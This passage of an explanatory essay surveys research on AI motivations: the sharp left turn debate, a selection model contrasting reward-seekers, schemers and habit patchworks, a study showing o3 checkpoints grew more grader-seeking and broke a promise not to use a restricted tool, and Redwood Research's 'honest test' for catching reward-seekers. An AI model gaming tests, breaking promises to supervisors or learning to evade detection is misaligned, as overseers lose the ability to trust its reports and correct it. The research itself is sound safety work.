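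The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can find the situations that would reveal that a model has learned a wrong rule. The critics' best evidence is that developers can keep adding such situations to training. The best reply is that some of them can't be tested safely, such as one in which an AI really could take power from its overseers. We know from evolution that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another, but not how often this would happen under training that people design and correct.

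### An argument that does need culling

One argument from evolution does depend on a process much like Grey's warehouse. Human abilities grew very quickly once people could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Some researchers expect AI's abilities to make a similar jump, called a "sharp left turn", without its alignment keeping up.

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the jump in human capabilities had a special cause. Each person learned a great deal in a lifetime, but almost none of it reached the genes, so the next person had to start again. Culture got around this problem by letting people pass on what they learned. AI developers don't have the same problem, because they put most of their computing power into one large model instead of splitting it among millions of separate training runs, and what the model learns stays in its weights.

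This is a strong objection to using human history to predict a jump in AI abilities. Those abilities could still grow suddenly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing more of the research, but that prediction would need its own evidence.

### Selection inside one model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post from late 2025, applies the idea of selection to patterns of computation inside a single model. A pattern might be "if a test is failing, fix the code" or "if a test is failing, special-case its expected answer". Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to high reward and weakens the others, without having to discard any models. One possible measure of a pattern's influence is the KL divergence between the model's behaviour with the pattern and without it.

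The post predicts that patterns will gain influence if they cause behaviour that strengthens them. Several very different motives could do this equally well:

- A fitness-seeker pursues high reward, or something closely connected to it, such as being the model that developers deploy.
- A schemer has some long-term goal and behaves well in training because it needs to be deployed to achieve that goal.
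- A patchwork of habits might include passing tests when writing code and pleasing the user when chatting, with no overall goal.

Training can put the motive that developers intend at a disadvantage. Suppose 5% of the tests used to reward a coding agent are wrong. A model that always writes the program the user asked for will fail those tests, while a model that special-cases the expected answers can pass them all. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by correcting the tests or by changing the instructions to match what the reward favours.

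High reward can't show which motive a model has, so predicting its motive also depends on what it learned in pretraining and which motives are easiest for a network to learn. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to examine when reinforcement learning on varied tasks favours reward-seeking. It might do so partly because a general strategy can improve with practice on every task, while a specialised habit improves only with practice on its own task.

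The difference matters after deployment. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that all of these motives would lead to cheating on tests when cheating earns reward. In a completely new situation, a patchwork of habits probably wouldn't turn into a competent plan, but a capable reward-seeker might find new ways to get what it pursues. The follow-up also says that models could change their goals by reflecting on them or by influencing one another, which the original left out and which may matter more than training.

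### Testing what a model pursues

Until recently, there was little direct evidence about these motives. A model that pursues its grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. Their work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The method has four steps:

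1. An AI model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model they want to test on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how much more often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it.

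The second preference is necessary because when the researchers changed only one party's preference in early trials, the models tended to assume that everyone else agreed. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models, each to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leaders). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each time.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

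Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Saved version | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

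The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in most attempts. According to the documents, OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded, so the model was doing what the grader rewarded rather than what the leaders preferred.

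Training a model to cheat can have a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. This version shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that a Kimi model trained to cheat changed far less.

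These results count against Ringer's claim that a learned goal will obviously not be to get more reward. They count less against Turner, because the researchers measured sensitivity to the grader, not whether reward was the model's main goal. A model might also please the grader only to protect some other goal, and the method doesn't distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake. The tests covered a few kinds of task, mostly coding, and versions of o3 that OpenAI hadn't released, and they don't show how often training on human preferences has the same effect. Still, the results show that a single model can become more of a reward-seeker during training, without any culling.

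### What if developers remove the reward-seekers?

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that models which pursue reward may be easier to catch than models which pursue deployment. Developers could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside a sealed system. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then withdraw it, while a model that wants to be deployed should refuse. But a reward-seeker might also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer.

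Culling is relevant here because developers choose which trained model to release. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 80 behave as intended, 18 pursue reward and 2 pursue deployment. If a test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and no other models, about 84 models remain. Models with a wrong goal fall from 20% to about 4.5% of the total, but more than half of them now pursue deployment, which the test can't detect.

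Training a model to pass the test could be worse than discarding the models that fail. Discarding models leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't teach any of them to hide a goal. Gradient descent changes the model in whatever way improves its result, and a reward-seeker could improve its result just by learning not to trust the offer. Redwood Research warns that keeping the test out of training may not be enough, because developers who keep adjusting their training until the results look good can also end up with a model that avoids detection.
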